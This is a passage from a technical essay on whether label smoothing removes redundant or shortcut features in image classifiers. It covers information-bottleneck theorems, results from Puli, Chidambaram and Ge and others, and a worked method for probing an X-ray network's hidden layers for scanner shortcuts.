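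Suppose, for example, that a third of the pictures show trucks that everybody recognises. Another third show blurred pets that 60% of annotators label "cat" and 40% "dog", and the last third show blurred pets with those percentages reversed. At α = 0.1, the best smoothed output carries 0.676 bits about the picture but only 0.661 about the label. An output that only separates pets from trucks, and is blank some of the time, can carry 0.676 bits about both the picture and the label. Some of the information in the smoothed output separates the two kinds of pet, which reveals little about the label an annotator will choose.

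A hospital that keeps one label per X-ray avoids this problem, even if some of its labels are wrong.

### A shortcut can reach the same optimum

Standard training ends up at the top corner of the curve, where T is the label. There, T contains no information about the ground under a cow beyond what the word "cow" already implies, so by this measure standard training has already removed the redundant feature. Raising α from 0 to 0.1 removes a further 0.72 bits, all of it information about the label. If smoothed networks do rely less on the ground, the reason must be how they learn, which the theorem does not cover.

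The theorem also does not determine which feature the network uses to classify. Suppose every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network classifies by shape and another by the ground. At α = 0.1 with two classes, both can assign the correct class a probability of 0.95 on every training picture, so they have the same loss and the same position on the curve. But the network that uses the ground assigns "camel" a probability of 0.95 when shown a cow on a beach.

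If the ground matches the label in only 90% of the pictures, a network cannot reach the optimum using the ground alone. But the theorem assumes a fully flexible model, so the network could memorise the exceptions, for instance from some accidental detail in each picture, and reach the same optimum as a network that uses shape.

A network that does not memorise the exceptions has a reason to learn the shape, but smoothing weakens that reason. With one-hot labels, the best classifier that uses only the ground has an average loss 0.325 higher than one that uses the shape. At α = 0.1, the difference is 0.206. But smoothing also removes the incentive to use the ground just to widen the gap, so its overall effect is unclear from the losses alone.

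The theorem's limits are plainer in an extreme case, where the labels of CIFAR-10 are shuffled at random and nothing in a picture determines its label. Each picture still has one label, and a flexible enough model can still match every target, so changing α traces exactly the same curve, with the same 2.60 bits at α = 0.1, although there is no core feature to find.

Kolchinsky and colleagues had already warned that a representation on the curve need not be useful, because every point on the diagonal can be reached by copying the label with some probability and otherwise outputting a blank. Kudo argues that label smoothing avoids such trivial solutions because its formula fixes how the compression happens, and because smoothing has been shown to help in practice. But the smoothed optimum is almost the same, since it amounts to copying the label with probability 1 − α and otherwise naming a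 class at random. Both solutions lose information by chance, without singling out any part of the image for removal, so the theorem does not explain the practical benefits of smoothing.

Any other loss whose best output depends only on the label, such as the confidence penalty, also puts T on the diagonal. For ten classes, a confidence penalty with β of about 0.24 has the same best output as label smoothing with α = 0.1.

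Which feature a network uses depends partly on which is easier to learn. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which two features predicted the label perfectly. They then trained probes, small classifiers that test what a network's hidden activations contain. When colour and shape both predicted the label, the probes recovered colour almost perfectly but shape much less well. When shape and texture both predicted it, the probes recovered shape better than texture. This order matched how easily probes could recover each feature before training. In some cases an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. The experiments did not test label smoothing, but they show that a network can represent one feature much better than another that is equally useful for the training task.

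Even a method designed as a bottleneck can keep a redundant feature. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, tested the variational bottleneck on a classification problem with two input numbers. The first ranges from −10 to 10, and its sign always gives the label. The second ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign matches the label 90% of the time but adds no information once the first is known. An ideal bottleneck would keep a single bit, the sign of the first number. The trained classifier used both numbers, so shifting the second by 1 was enough to cause errors. Korshunova and colleagues could not say whether the cause was the training procedure, the approximate loss or something else.

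In another of their toy problems, with one strong feature and 100 weak ones, the bottleneck did seem to reduce reliance on the weak features, but only when the network drew its code at random at test time. The weak features were not redundant, because they added information about the label.

### Hidden layers and adversarial attacks

Kudo acknowledges that a network could compress its output while its internal layers stay redundant, and calls this a theoretical gap. In a network where each layer receives only the output of the one before, information about the input can fall from layer to layer but cannot rise. The earlier layers therefore hold at least the 2.60 bits found in the output, but that figure sets no upper limit on what they hold. An X-ray classifier could encode the scanner type in an early layer, use it to reach a diagnosis, and still produce a perfectly compressed output.

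Müller and colleagues found some direct evidence of compression before the output. Using 300 training pictures of aeroplanes and 300 of dogs, they estimated how much information the gap between the two classes' scores contained about which of the 600 pictures the network was given. The estimate rose early in training and then fell, especially with label smoothing, to slightly more than one bit. One bit is enough to separate aeroplanes from dogs, so almost all other information about the picture was missing from the gap. But that bit could come from the dog, the sky behind the aeroplane or any other feature that separates the two classes.

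The same paper shows that smoothing discards information about how much each example resembles other classes. A network trained without smoothing represents some pictures of poodles as more like a fish than others, but one trained with smoothing represents all the poodles in its training set as about equally unlike a fish. The lost information matters when a second network learns from the first one's outputs. On handwritten digits, smoothing cut the first network's error from 0.67% to 0.59%, but the second network's error rose from 0.74% to 0.91%. The comparison network used dropout, a different regularisation method, so this was not a test of smoothing alone. Still, the result suggests that smoothing removes useful differences within a class as well as unwanted ones.

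Kudo's own evidence about the inside of the network comes from experiments, a probe on Occluded CIFAR and saliency maps of cluttered digits.

Kudo also notes that label smoothing differs from other bottleneck methods in how it affects robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input chosen to cause a mistake. Alemi and colleagues reported that the variational bottleneck made networks more robust to these attacks, whereas Kudo cites earlier work in which label smoothing made them less robust. If both methods compressed the input in the same way, one might expect them to affect robustness similarly.

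Later tests make the difference less clear. Korshunova and colleagues repeated attacks on variational bottleneck networks from many random starting points and reduced the networks' accuracy on handwritten digits to zero. The earlier attacks had failed because the networks' gradients, the slopes an attack follows to find a damaging change, were misleading. On CIFAR-10, however, a related bottleneck method kept up to 15.8% accuracy under the strongest attacks, while an ordinary network kept none.

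Label smoothing shows a similar pattern. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, a CIFAR-10 network trained with α = 0.9 kept about 75% accuracy under a standard attack but only 0.15% under one with better-chosen starting points. Both methods can therefore look much more robust than they are, and neither result shows whether smoothing works like other bottlenecks inside the network.

### Choosing α

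The theorem gives no best value for α, since every setting is optimal for its own level of compression. According to *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020), no earlier work had given guidance on choosing α. The common choice of 0.1 has some experimental support. Pereyra and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 0.5 or higher and found 0.1 best for digits, CIFAR-10, language modelling and translation, and 0.2 best for one speech dataset.

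Other searches favoured more smoothing. Meister and colleagues found that α values of about 0.26, 0.33 and 0.41 worked best on three translation datasets. On a German–English set, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 35.7 without smoothing, 36.9 at α = 0.1 and 37.2 at α = 0.33. A tuned confidence penalty reached 37.5, and Meister and colleagues concluded that label smoothing has no special advantage once the strength of each penalty is tuned. In one of Müller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy improved up to α = 0.6, where T carries only 0.61 bits about the label, so the number of bits is a poor guide to accuracy.

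The effect of α also depends on the number of classes. At 0.1, T keeps 85% of the label's information with 1,000 balanced classes, 78% with ten and 71% with two. The best gap between scores shrinks from 9.1 to 4.5 to 2.9. A two-class pneumonia classifier would need an α of about 0.02 to match the best gap of a ten-class network at 0.1, so a hospital should not copy the ImageNet setting without adjusting it.

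Most of these searches chose α by accuracy or loss on data much like the training data, which cannot show whether a network relies on the scanner. To reduce that reliance, the hospital should compare several values of α, including zero, on pictures where guessing from the scanner would give the wrong diagnosis. If it plans to send doubtful cases to a radiologist, it should also compare the networks' uncertainty estimates, which smoothing made worse in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*.

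## Checking whether the shortcut varies within a class

Label smoothing can discourage or encourage a shortcut, depending largely on how much the shortcut varies among examples with the same label. If some cows stand on grass and others on sand, the ground varies within the class "cow", and smoothing encourages the classifier to use the cow's shape instead. If every cow stands on grass, the ground varies less than the shape, so smoothing encourages the classifier to use the ground.

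This explains why two theoretical papers suggest opposite effects of label smoothing on shortcut learning. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, attribute shortcut learning to training that keeps increasing the margin, which smoothing limits. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *For Better or For Worse?*, prove that smoothing can lead a linear classifier to rely on a shortcut.

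### Why standard training keeps a redundant shortcut

Puli and colleagues study a model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and an input of d numbers:

x = (B·z, y, δ).

The core feature is y itself, so the shortcut, z, is redundant. The shortcut equals y in 90% of training examples but only 10% of test examples. The factor B makes the shortcut larger than the core feature, so it is faster to learn. The remaining d − 2 numbers, δ, are random nuisance features.

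In the paper's simulation, with 1,000 training examples, d = 300 and B = 10, a linear classifier trained in the standard way got every training example right but fewer than 40% of test examples. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't. The training loss had fallen to around one billionth, so the test errors were not due to incomplete training.

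The result depends on which of the many perfect solutions training finds. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and in this model the margin is y times that score. When a linear classifier can separate the classes, standard training moves towards the max-margin solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it. The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 has the same effect and adds 0.01 to the sum of squares instead of 1.

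A classifier that uses only the shortcut gets the exceptions wrong. But each exception has its own random pattern of nuisance features, which the classifier can memorise with many small weights. This corrects its predictions for the exceptions in the training data but not for new ones. Ahuja and colleagues' simple example, in which standard training slowly stops using the unwanted feature, has no nuisance features to memorise.

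Theorem 1 makes the argument precise. Let n be the number of training examples and k the number of exceptions, and let w(z) and w(y) be the weights on the shortcut and the core feature. If n is large enough and

k < n/10, d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n), B > C₂·√(d/k),

then with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n) the max-margin solution has B·w(z) > w(y). The shortcut then outweighs the core feature, and the classifier gets at least half of all new exceptions wrong. The proof sets C₁ at several million, so the theorem does not formally cover the simulation, which has only 300 features. The simulation is separate evidence that the effect occurs at ordinary sizes.

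A small neural network failed in the same way, with under 40% test accuracy after 40,000 passes through the data. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers often use to reduce memorising, did not solve the problem either. In a version with 800 features, the linear classifier reached about 50% accuracy with the best weight decay setting, and stronger weight decay made it less accurate than using none.

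### Losses that even out the margins

By Theorem 2, if there are more examples than features and a linear classifier has exactly the same margin b on every training example, then with probability 1 its weight is b on the core feature and zero on every other feature, including the shortcut. Relying on the shortcut would raise the margin on most examples and lower it on the exceptions, and the nuisance features can't cancel that difference on every example at once.

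Puli and colleagues therefore tested four losses that fall as the margin m grows and then rise again beyond some point:

- Spectral decoupling, which Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced in 2021 for other reasons, adds λ·m² to the ordinary loss.
- A log penalty adds λ·log(1 + m²).
- σ-damp shrinks the margin by a growing factor before computing the loss.
- σ-stitch uses the ordinary loss up to a threshold and its mirror image after it.

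All four reached 100% or close to it on the linear model's test data. Puli and colleagues then used them to fine-tune larger networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to classify hair colour and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
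|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Log penalty | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.4% |
| σ-damp | 78.6% | 79.4% | 69.6% |
| σ-stitch | 75.9% | 81.1% | 67.8% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and the standard deviation for standard training on CelebA was 9.4 points. The settings also came from validation data with group labels, which a hospital may not have. Without those labels, spectral decoupling still scored higher, with 78.7%, 70.3% and 67.8% against 69.1%, 57.5% and 60.7% for standard training.

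On CelebA, changing the learning rate and weight decay shifted the worst-group accuracy of the baseline, standard training, by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues think that large values of both stop the margins from growing and so have a similar effect to the other losses. Researchers who compare label smoothing with a poorly tuned baseline could easily attribute to smoothing a gain that better tuning would also have produced.

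Puli and colleagues did not test label smoothing, but their argument extends to it because smoothing also has a best margin, which is ln 19 (about 2.94) for two classes at α = 0.1. In the linear model, the core feature can give every example exactly this margin, and by Theorem 2 nothing else can, so the best smoothed classifier ignores the shortcut completely.

The gains in the table may still not carry over to smoothing, because smoothing penalises large margins much less. At a margin of 10, the smoothed loss rises by 0.05 for each further unit of margin, while the loss with spectral decoupling (λ = 0.1) rises by 2. Puli and colleagues also tuned separate targets for each class, because their datasets had many more examples of one class than the other, whereas ordinary label smoothing treats all classes alike.

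### When smoothing favours the shortcut

Chidambaram and Ge reach the opposite result by assuming that the shortcut is the feature that varies less. They divide the inputs of a linear classifier into a low-variance part, such as a fixed background, and a high-variance part, such as the object in front of it. The object separates the classes by a wider gap.

Theorem 3.3 covers standard training with weight decay. Suppose that for every direction in the low-variance part, some direction in the high-variance part gives every example a larger margin. Then the best classifier has at least half of its squared weight on the high-variance part, as does the max-margin solution.

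Theorem 3.6 applies to label smoothing at any α between 0 and 1, provided that the low-variance part is informative on average and the high-variance part has some variance in every direction within a class. As the within-class variance of the low-variance part shrinks to zero, so does every best classifier's weight on the high-variance part, no matter how well that part separates the classes. The same result holds for Mixup (Theorem 3.7), which blends pairs of training pictures and their labels in the same proportion.

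For other kinds of model, including neural networks, Proposition 3.9 gives a weaker result about outputs. If g(X) is the list of predicted probabilities, then

smoothed loss ≥ its minimum + C · Σ P(y) · Var(g(X) | y),

where the sum runs over the classes and C is a positive constant. A network can't reach a low smoothed loss while its predictions vary much within a class. But the bound also holds for one-hot labels, with C = 1/2, by a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, so it does not separate smoothing from standard training.

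The two losses treat the scores behind the probabilities differently. Score margins of 5 and 15 both give the true class a probability above 0.99, but smoothing penalises the margin of 15 more, so it discourages uneven scores even when the probabilities are almost identical.

Chidambaram and Ge tested the theory with a shortcut in a single pixel. They trained linear classifiers to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, and apples from aquarium fish in CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They set the red value of the top-left pixel to 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other in every training picture, and left the test pictures unchanged. They tried 20 values each of weight decay, smoothing strength α (from 0 to 0.75) and Mixup strength, with five runs for each value. Test error was high at every strength of smoothing and Mixup, and much lower at every positive level of weight decay.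 They confirmed from the trained weights that the smoothed classifiers relied on the pixel.

This test is harsh because Chidambaram and Ge scaled the pictures so that typical pixel values were around 1, ten times the size of the planted signal. A weight that moves the score by 1 in training therefore moves it by about 10 on a test picture, in a direction unrelated to the label, so even modest reliance on the pixel can ruin the predictions.

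The other test used a more natural shortcut. Each of the ten handwritten digits had its own background colour in training, and the colours were swapped among the digits in the test pictures. The colours were so faint (at most 16 out of 255) that a person could hardly tell them apart. A small neural network with one hidden layer again had high test error at every strength of smoothing and Mixup, and much lower error with any weight decay.

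These experiments do not show that smoothing is worse than standard training without weight decay, because error was also high at α = 0, where there is no smoothing. Chidambaram and Ge acknowledge that their experiments are small. They also varied one method at a time, whereas engineers commonly use smoothing and weight decay together.

Weight decay did well because the shortcuts were faint. To move the score by 1 using a pixel of size 0.1, a classifier needs a weight of 10, and weight decay penalises the square of the weight, which is 100. In Puli and colleagues' model the shortcut has size 10, so the weight is only 0.1 and its square is 0.01. Weight decay therefore discourages reliance on the faint shortcuts but encourages it in Puli and colleagues' model. Chidambaram and Ge say that, on the digits, label smoothing would still fail if the backgrounds were brighter, but weight decay succeeds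 only when they are faint.

### Weighing the mean against the variance

Both sets of results follow from one approximation. The proof of Theorem 3.6 gives the slope and curvature of the smoothed loss, and near the best margin m* these make it roughly

minimum + ½·c·(m − m*)², with c = (α/2)(1 − α/2).

At α = 0.1, m* is 2.94 and c is 0.0475. Minimising the smoothed loss is then close to minimising the average squared distance from a target margin, which equals

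(average margin − m*)² + variance of the margin.

Now flip the sign of every feature for one of the two classes, so that positive values always point to the true class. Let feature i have mean μ(i) and variance s(i)² after this, and suppose the features are independent given the class. A linear classifier with weights w(i) has an average margin of Σ w(i)·μ(i) and a variance of Σ w(i)²·s(i)². The best weights are proportional to

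μ(i) / s(i)².

This is also the rule of linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating groups.

Suppose the core feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the shortcut has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The shortcut then gets 25 times the core feature's weight (1/0.01 compared with 1/0.25), so if it reverses in a new domain, the classifier gets nearly everything wrong. This can happen even when the shortcut is redundant. If the core feature's values are spread evenly between 0.13 and 1.87, its sign always gives the right label, but its standard deviation is still 0.5 and the weights are the same. The max-margin solution would also give the shortcut more weight here, but about 6 times as much if the shortcut's values are evenly spread too.

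Suppose instead that the core feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the shortcut is +1 in 90% of examples and −1 in the rest. The shortcut's mean is 0.8 and its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so the ratio of the core feature's weight to the shortcut's is 100 to 2.2. The classifier then stays accurate if the shortcut reverses.

Both papers are right about their own data. The first case resembles Chidambaram and Ge's experiments, where the pixel and the background colour had no exceptions. The second resembles Puli and colleagues' model, where the core feature never varies within a class and the shortcut has many exceptions.

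For a shortcut that takes the values +1 and −1, everything depends on how often it is right in training:

| Shortcut right in training | Mean | Variance | Mean ÷ variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 2.2 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.19 | 4.7 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.040 | 25 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.0040 | 250 |

A core feature with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 has a score of 4, so it gets more weight than a shortcut that is right 90% of the time but less than one that is right 95%.

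The ratio does not depend on the smoothing strength α. A higher α lowers the target margin and shrinks all the weights together, without changing which feature dominates. This fits the finding that smoothing failed at every strength, and suggests that tuning α will not help when the shortcut is the steadier feature.

The size of a feature also doesn't affect how much it contributes to the best smoothed classifier's score. If the shortcut becomes ten times larger, its best weight becomes ten times smaller. The max-margin solution and weight decay, by contrast, both favour large features.

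The approximation is less accurate when margins vary widely, because the true smoothed loss rises faster than the squared distance when the margin is below the target and more slowly when it is above. The approximation therefore understates the penalty for misclassifying exceptions, the examples where the shortcut is wrong. With the core feature evenly spread between 0.13 and 1.87 and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the approximation weights the core feature and the shortcut 4 to 2.2, while minimising the exact loss gives nearly 3 to 1. The classifier that minimises the exact loss still gets about one in eight of the exceptions wrong, although the core feature alone would get them all right.

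Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can turn a varying core feature into a steady one, for instance by mapping every patch in a lung above a certain size to the same value. The relevant variance is therefore what remains after the network has processed the picture. A feature that is hard to process, such as the shape of an animal seen from many angles, is likely to stay more variable than a plain patch of colour.

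### What newer theory adds

If large margins were the whole cause of shortcuts, controlling them would be enough. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that it isn't. They study linear networks on data that fall into clusters, such as a large cluster of cows on grass and a small one of cows on sand. When the network minimises squared error and the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster k has size

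π(k)·‖μ(k)‖ / (V + π(k)·‖μ(k)‖²),

where π(k) is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ(k)‖ is the distance of its centre from zero and V is the average variance inside the clusters.

Suppose all centres are at distance 1, and compare a cluster with 45% of the data to one with 5%. If V is 1, the weights are 0.31 and 0.048, so the large cluster counts more than six times as much. If V is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, which are nearly equal. When the pictures vary more, for any reason, the common combinations dominate more, and so does the shortcut.

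Lim and colleagues also prove that as the strength of spectral decoupling grows without limit, the ratios between the classifier's weights approach those produced by squared error. Controlling the margins more tightly therefore produces a classifier that still uses shortcuts. Label smoothing behaves like squared error near its target margin, so it may also leave the classifier using shortcuts.

Lim and colleagues' experiments support this, some more strongly than others. On digits where colour matched the label in 95% of training pictures and half of the test pictures, a small network reached about 92% accuracy with ordinary cross-entropy, squared error or spectral decoupling, compared with above 98% when it was trained on ordinary digits. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the network's predictions matched a set of shortcut-based labels slightly better than the true ones (83% against 82% on Waterbirds),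 but this is weak evidence because Lim and colleagues chose those labels by looking at the predictions. They also tested spectral decoupling at only one strength, whereas Puli and colleagues tuned it.

The calculations so far compare finished classifiers, but a network may take a long time to reach the best one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network during training with ordinary cross-entropy. The core feature is whether two inputs differ in sign, which no linear classifier can compute, and the shortcut is a single input that usually matches the label. The network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once the examples where the shortcut matches the label have large margins, they hardly affect training, and the network almost stops learning the core feature. If exceptions are rare enough,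 accuracy on them falls towards zero, even when there is enough data to learn the core feature without the shortcut present.

With more exceptions, the simulations suggest that the network does learn the core feature eventually, although it never fully drops the shortcut. In a simplified calculation for one neuron, the core feature grows at the rate

2p(1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/p),

where p is the share of exceptions. That is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. LaBonte and Muthukumar did not consider label smoothing, but putting a smoothed loss with α = 0.1 into the same equations lowers the rate at 10% from 0.40 to 0.29. By this estimate, smoothing delays the moment when the core feature takes over, because it reduces the penalty for getting exceptions wrong. The estimate ignores everything that happens between neurons.

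The size of a feature also matters more in real networks than in the best linear solution. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. In one test, a standard image network classified pictures by the colours of a circle and a square. It relied too much on the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape's colour was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and small in linear ones. A background usually covers more pixels than the object, so a network may rely on the background more than its mean and variance would suggest.

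More exceptions to a shortcut can also make a model less likely to learn the true rule. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even, with the parity of the largest number as a shortcut. Two-layer models with two attention heads learned the true rule in none of 30 runs when the shortcut was right half the time, and in 23 of 30 when it was right 90% of the time. Single-layer models with one head learned it in 10 runs when the shortcut was right half the time, and in none when it was right 90% of the time. Chou and Hoang suggest that once a capable model has learned the shortcut, the exceptions dominate what it learns next. The task is very different from image classification, but the result is a reason to test a network rather than infer its behaviour from the data alone.

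### Measuring the variation in a dataset

A hospital can start by counting the exceptions in each class, which are pneumonia pictures from the fixed scanner and healthy pictures from the portable one. With 10% exceptions, the scanner varies a good deal within each class, and smoothing may help. A metal token that appears on 99.9% of pneumonia pictures and 0.1% of healthy ones hardly varies within either class. Smoothing then strongly favours a network that uses the token, even if the token is redundant because radiologists assigned every label from the lungs alone.

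The hospital also needs to measure the core feature, for example by having radiologists grade the cloudiness of each lung on a scale where zero marks the boundary between healthy and ill. It can then compare the grade and the scanner by their squared mean divided by their variance, a ratio that does not depend on the units. A grade with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 scores 4, a scanner with 10% exceptions scores 1.8, and the token scores about 250. If the two features are related within a class, for example because sicker patients have larger patches and more often go to the portable scanner, the calculation also needs their covariance.

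These numbers indicate a risk rather than predict the result, because a network is not given the grades and may process the picture in ways that make the patch more or less consistent. They are most useful when the scores differ widely. If the shortcut scores far higher than the core feature, the hospital should change the data before it changes the loss, by covering the token or adding pictures that lack it. It should also be careful about removing unusual pictures as outliers, since those may be the only exceptions it has.

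## Probing the hidden layers

Even when a smoothed classifier's output is fully compressed, its hidden layers can still encode which scanner took an X-ray. A probe, a small classifier trained on those layers, can detect this. Kudo used probes to show that smoothed networks carry less information about a nuisance feature. Testing for a redundant feature takes more care, because a probe can partly infer the feature from the label.

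### How to run a probe

The basic test has five steps:

1. Train one network with label smoothing and an otherwise identical one with one-hot labels.
2. Freeze both networks, so that their weights no longer change.
3. Show each network some pictures and record the activations in its penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the class scores.
4. For each network, train a probe to predict the unwanted feature from these activations.
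5. Measure the probe's accuracy on pictures that neither the network nor the probe has seen.

If the feature has ten equally common values, guessing is right 10% of the time, so a probe that scores 10% has found no information about the feature. A higher score means the layer contains some, and the difference between the two networks' scores estimates the effect of smoothing. Results vary with a network's random starting weights, so each kind of network needs several training runs.

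Subtracting the probe's average cross-entropy on new pictures from the feature's entropy also gives a minimum for the information the layer holds about the feature. A feature with ten equally common values has an entropy of 3.32 bits, so if the probe's cross-entropy is 2.32 bits, the layer holds at least 1 bit, though a better probe might find more.

A probe can score low on a feature that the network still encodes. Label smoothing shrinks the range of a network's activations. If the differences in activation that encode a feature shrink to a tenth of their size, a probe needs weights ten times larger to read it, and a penalty on large weights may prevent this. Researchers can correct for this by rescaling the activations of the networks trained with and without smoothing to the same spread, and tuning the probe separately for each.

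Tuning can strongly affect probing results. Zhou and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet with and without label smoothing, then trained linear classifiers on their frozen activations to recognise the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy was 81.4% without smoothing and 74.6% with it. When they searched a wider range of weight penalties, accuracy rose to 91.7% and 90.1%, so most of the original gap came from the tuning.

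### Kudo's Occluded CIFAR experiment

Kudo's experiment uses Occluded CIFAR, a dataset that *Information Dropout* (2016) introduced to test another bottleneck method. Each image is a CIFAR-10 photograph partly covered by a randomly chosen handwritten digit from MNIST. The task is to classify the photograph. The digit is a nuisance feature because a 7 is as likely to cover a ship as a frog.

Kudo trained a ResNet-56, a common image network, for 160 passes through the data, with and without label smoothing, and left out weight decay so that it would not obscure the effect of smoothing. Kudo then trained new models to recognise the digit from the penultimate layer, and ran five trials.

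The probes recovered the digit less accurately from the smoothed networks. Kudo gives the accuracies only in a graph and calls the loss of digit information significant. Kudo does not describe how the probes were designed or tuned, so it is hard to tell how much of the digit information disappeared and how much only became harder for the probes to extract.

Smoothing did not significantly improve accuracy on the photographs. Kudo suggests that the training settings, which suited networks without smoothing, may have hidden a benefit. Even so, the experiment shows that a network can lose irrelevant information without classifying better.

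Other work on the same dataset supports Kudo's starting point. *Drop-Bottleneck* (2021) found that a network trained to classify the photographs without a bottleneck still carries much information about the digits. It also found that the random noise some bottleneck methods add can hide the digit from a probe without removing it. When the noise was switched off, the digit stayed hidden with the paper's own method but not with the variational bottleneck. Label smoothing adds no noise to the activations, so Kudo's result does not have this problem.

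However, the digit is an easy case because it never helps to classify the photograph and varies as much within each class as it does overall. Smoothing discourages that kind of variation. A redundant cue such as the scanner does help to classify most training pictures, and if it hardly varies within a class, smoothing may even favour it, as in Chidambaram and Ge's experiments.

### Probing for a redundant feature

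Suppose a radiologist labels X-rays from the lungs alone, and which of two scanners was used matches the diagnosis in 90% of images. A probe can identify the scanner with 90% accuracy from a network that keeps only the diagnosis, and with 100% accuracy from one that stores both. Ignoring the scanner and recording it perfectly therefore differ by only 10 points of probe accuracy, so comparing the probe with the 50% expected from a coin toss would be misleading.

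The same problem appears in bits. If Z is the layer's activations, R the scanner and Y the diagnosis, and Z determines Y, then

I(Z; R) = I(Y; R) + I(Z; R | Y).

The first term on the right is 0.53 bits here, and no network that keeps the diagnosis can remove it. The second term is the information about the scanner beyond what the diagnosis implies, and it can range from 0 to 0.47 bits. Kudo recognised that this kind of experiment is difficult for redundant features because they correlate with the label, and used saliency maps for them instead.

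Probing within one class would remove the first term. The hospital could take only healthy pictures, with equal numbers from the portable and the fixed scanner, and train a probe to tell the scanners apart. Because all the pictures have the same label, the probe cannot use the label to identify the scanner. Its accuracy would now be 50% on a network that keeps only the diagnosis, but still 100% on one that records the scanner. The hospital should then repeat the test on the pneumonia pictures, because a network may record the scanner in one class but not the other.

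Three details affect the result:

- **Rare pictures.** In this example, only 50 of every 1,000 X-rays are healthy pictures from the portable scanner. A probe tested on 50 pictures from each scanner has a standard error of about 5 points when it is guessing, so a score of 55% means little.
- **Differences in the core feature.** If patches are larger on portable pictures, the probe can recognise the scanner by patch size, so the hospital should again compare pictures with the same patch grade.
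- **New pictures.** A network can memorise the exceptions in its training data and give them the same activations as other pictures in their class. A probe on those pictures would find no trace of the scanner, even if the network relied on it everywhere else.

The method fails if the shortcut has no exceptions. When every pneumonia picture comes from the portable scanner and every healthy one from the fixed scanner, neither class has pictures from both scanners to compare.

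### Information a network carries but does not use

A successful probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose the penultimate layer has two activations, a for the patch and b for the scanner, and the pneumonia score is 3a + 0b. A probe can read the scanner perfectly from b, but changing b never changes the diagnosis. If the score were 0a + 3b, the probe would do equally well, but the diagnosis would depend entirely on the scanner.

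A negative result is more informative because the network computes its scores from the penultimate layer alone. If that layer contains no information about the scanner among images of the same class, the scores don't either. This holds only for images like those in the test, and a weak probe can miss information that the final layer uses.

Earlier layers may also keep information that the penultimate layer drops. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared networks trained with nine different losses, including label smoothing. Their activations were very similar except in about the last third of the layers, where they differed consistently. Label smoothing is therefore unlikely to remove information about the scanner from the early layers, which matters if the hospital plans to reuse them for another task.

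### Useful differences that smoothing removes

Müller and colleagues explain geometrically why smoothing compresses the penultimate layer. The final layer holds a template for each class, and a class's score is high when a picture's activations lie close to its template. Smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same target, so a picture's activations should lie close to the correct class's template and equally far from all the others.

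*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* projects activations onto the plane through three classes' templates, which are their weight vectors in the output layer. Networks trained with one-hot labels produced broad clusters. With label smoothing (α = 0.1), the training images formed tight clusters at the corners of a regular triangle. On CIFAR-10, the two networks were about equally accurate (86.8% without smoothing and 86.7% with it), so tighter clusters do not guarantee better predictions.

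Tight clusters are a disadvantage in distillation, which trains a student network on the outputs of a teacher network. Müller and colleagues distilled a ResNet-56 into an AlexNet, an older design with fewer layers, on CIFAR-10. Students of teachers trained without label smoothing did better than AlexNets trained directly with it. Teachers trained with label smoothing were more accurate, but their outputs contained little information beyond the label, and their students did no better than the directly trained AlexNets and sometimes did worse.

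*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) points out that tighter clusters also move similar classes further apart, which partly offsets this loss. In language models, *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that distillation helps most with tokens (words or parts of words) that are hard to predict. It calculated that label smoothing should help most with easy ones, but did not measure this directly. Label smoothing's uniform soft targets are therefore a poor substitute for a teacher's outputs.

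### Transfer to new classes

Kornblith and colleagues measured how tightly networks cluster each class and whether this affects new tasks. They defined the distance between two pictures as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their activations, and class separation as

R² = 1 − (average distance within a class) / (average distance overall).

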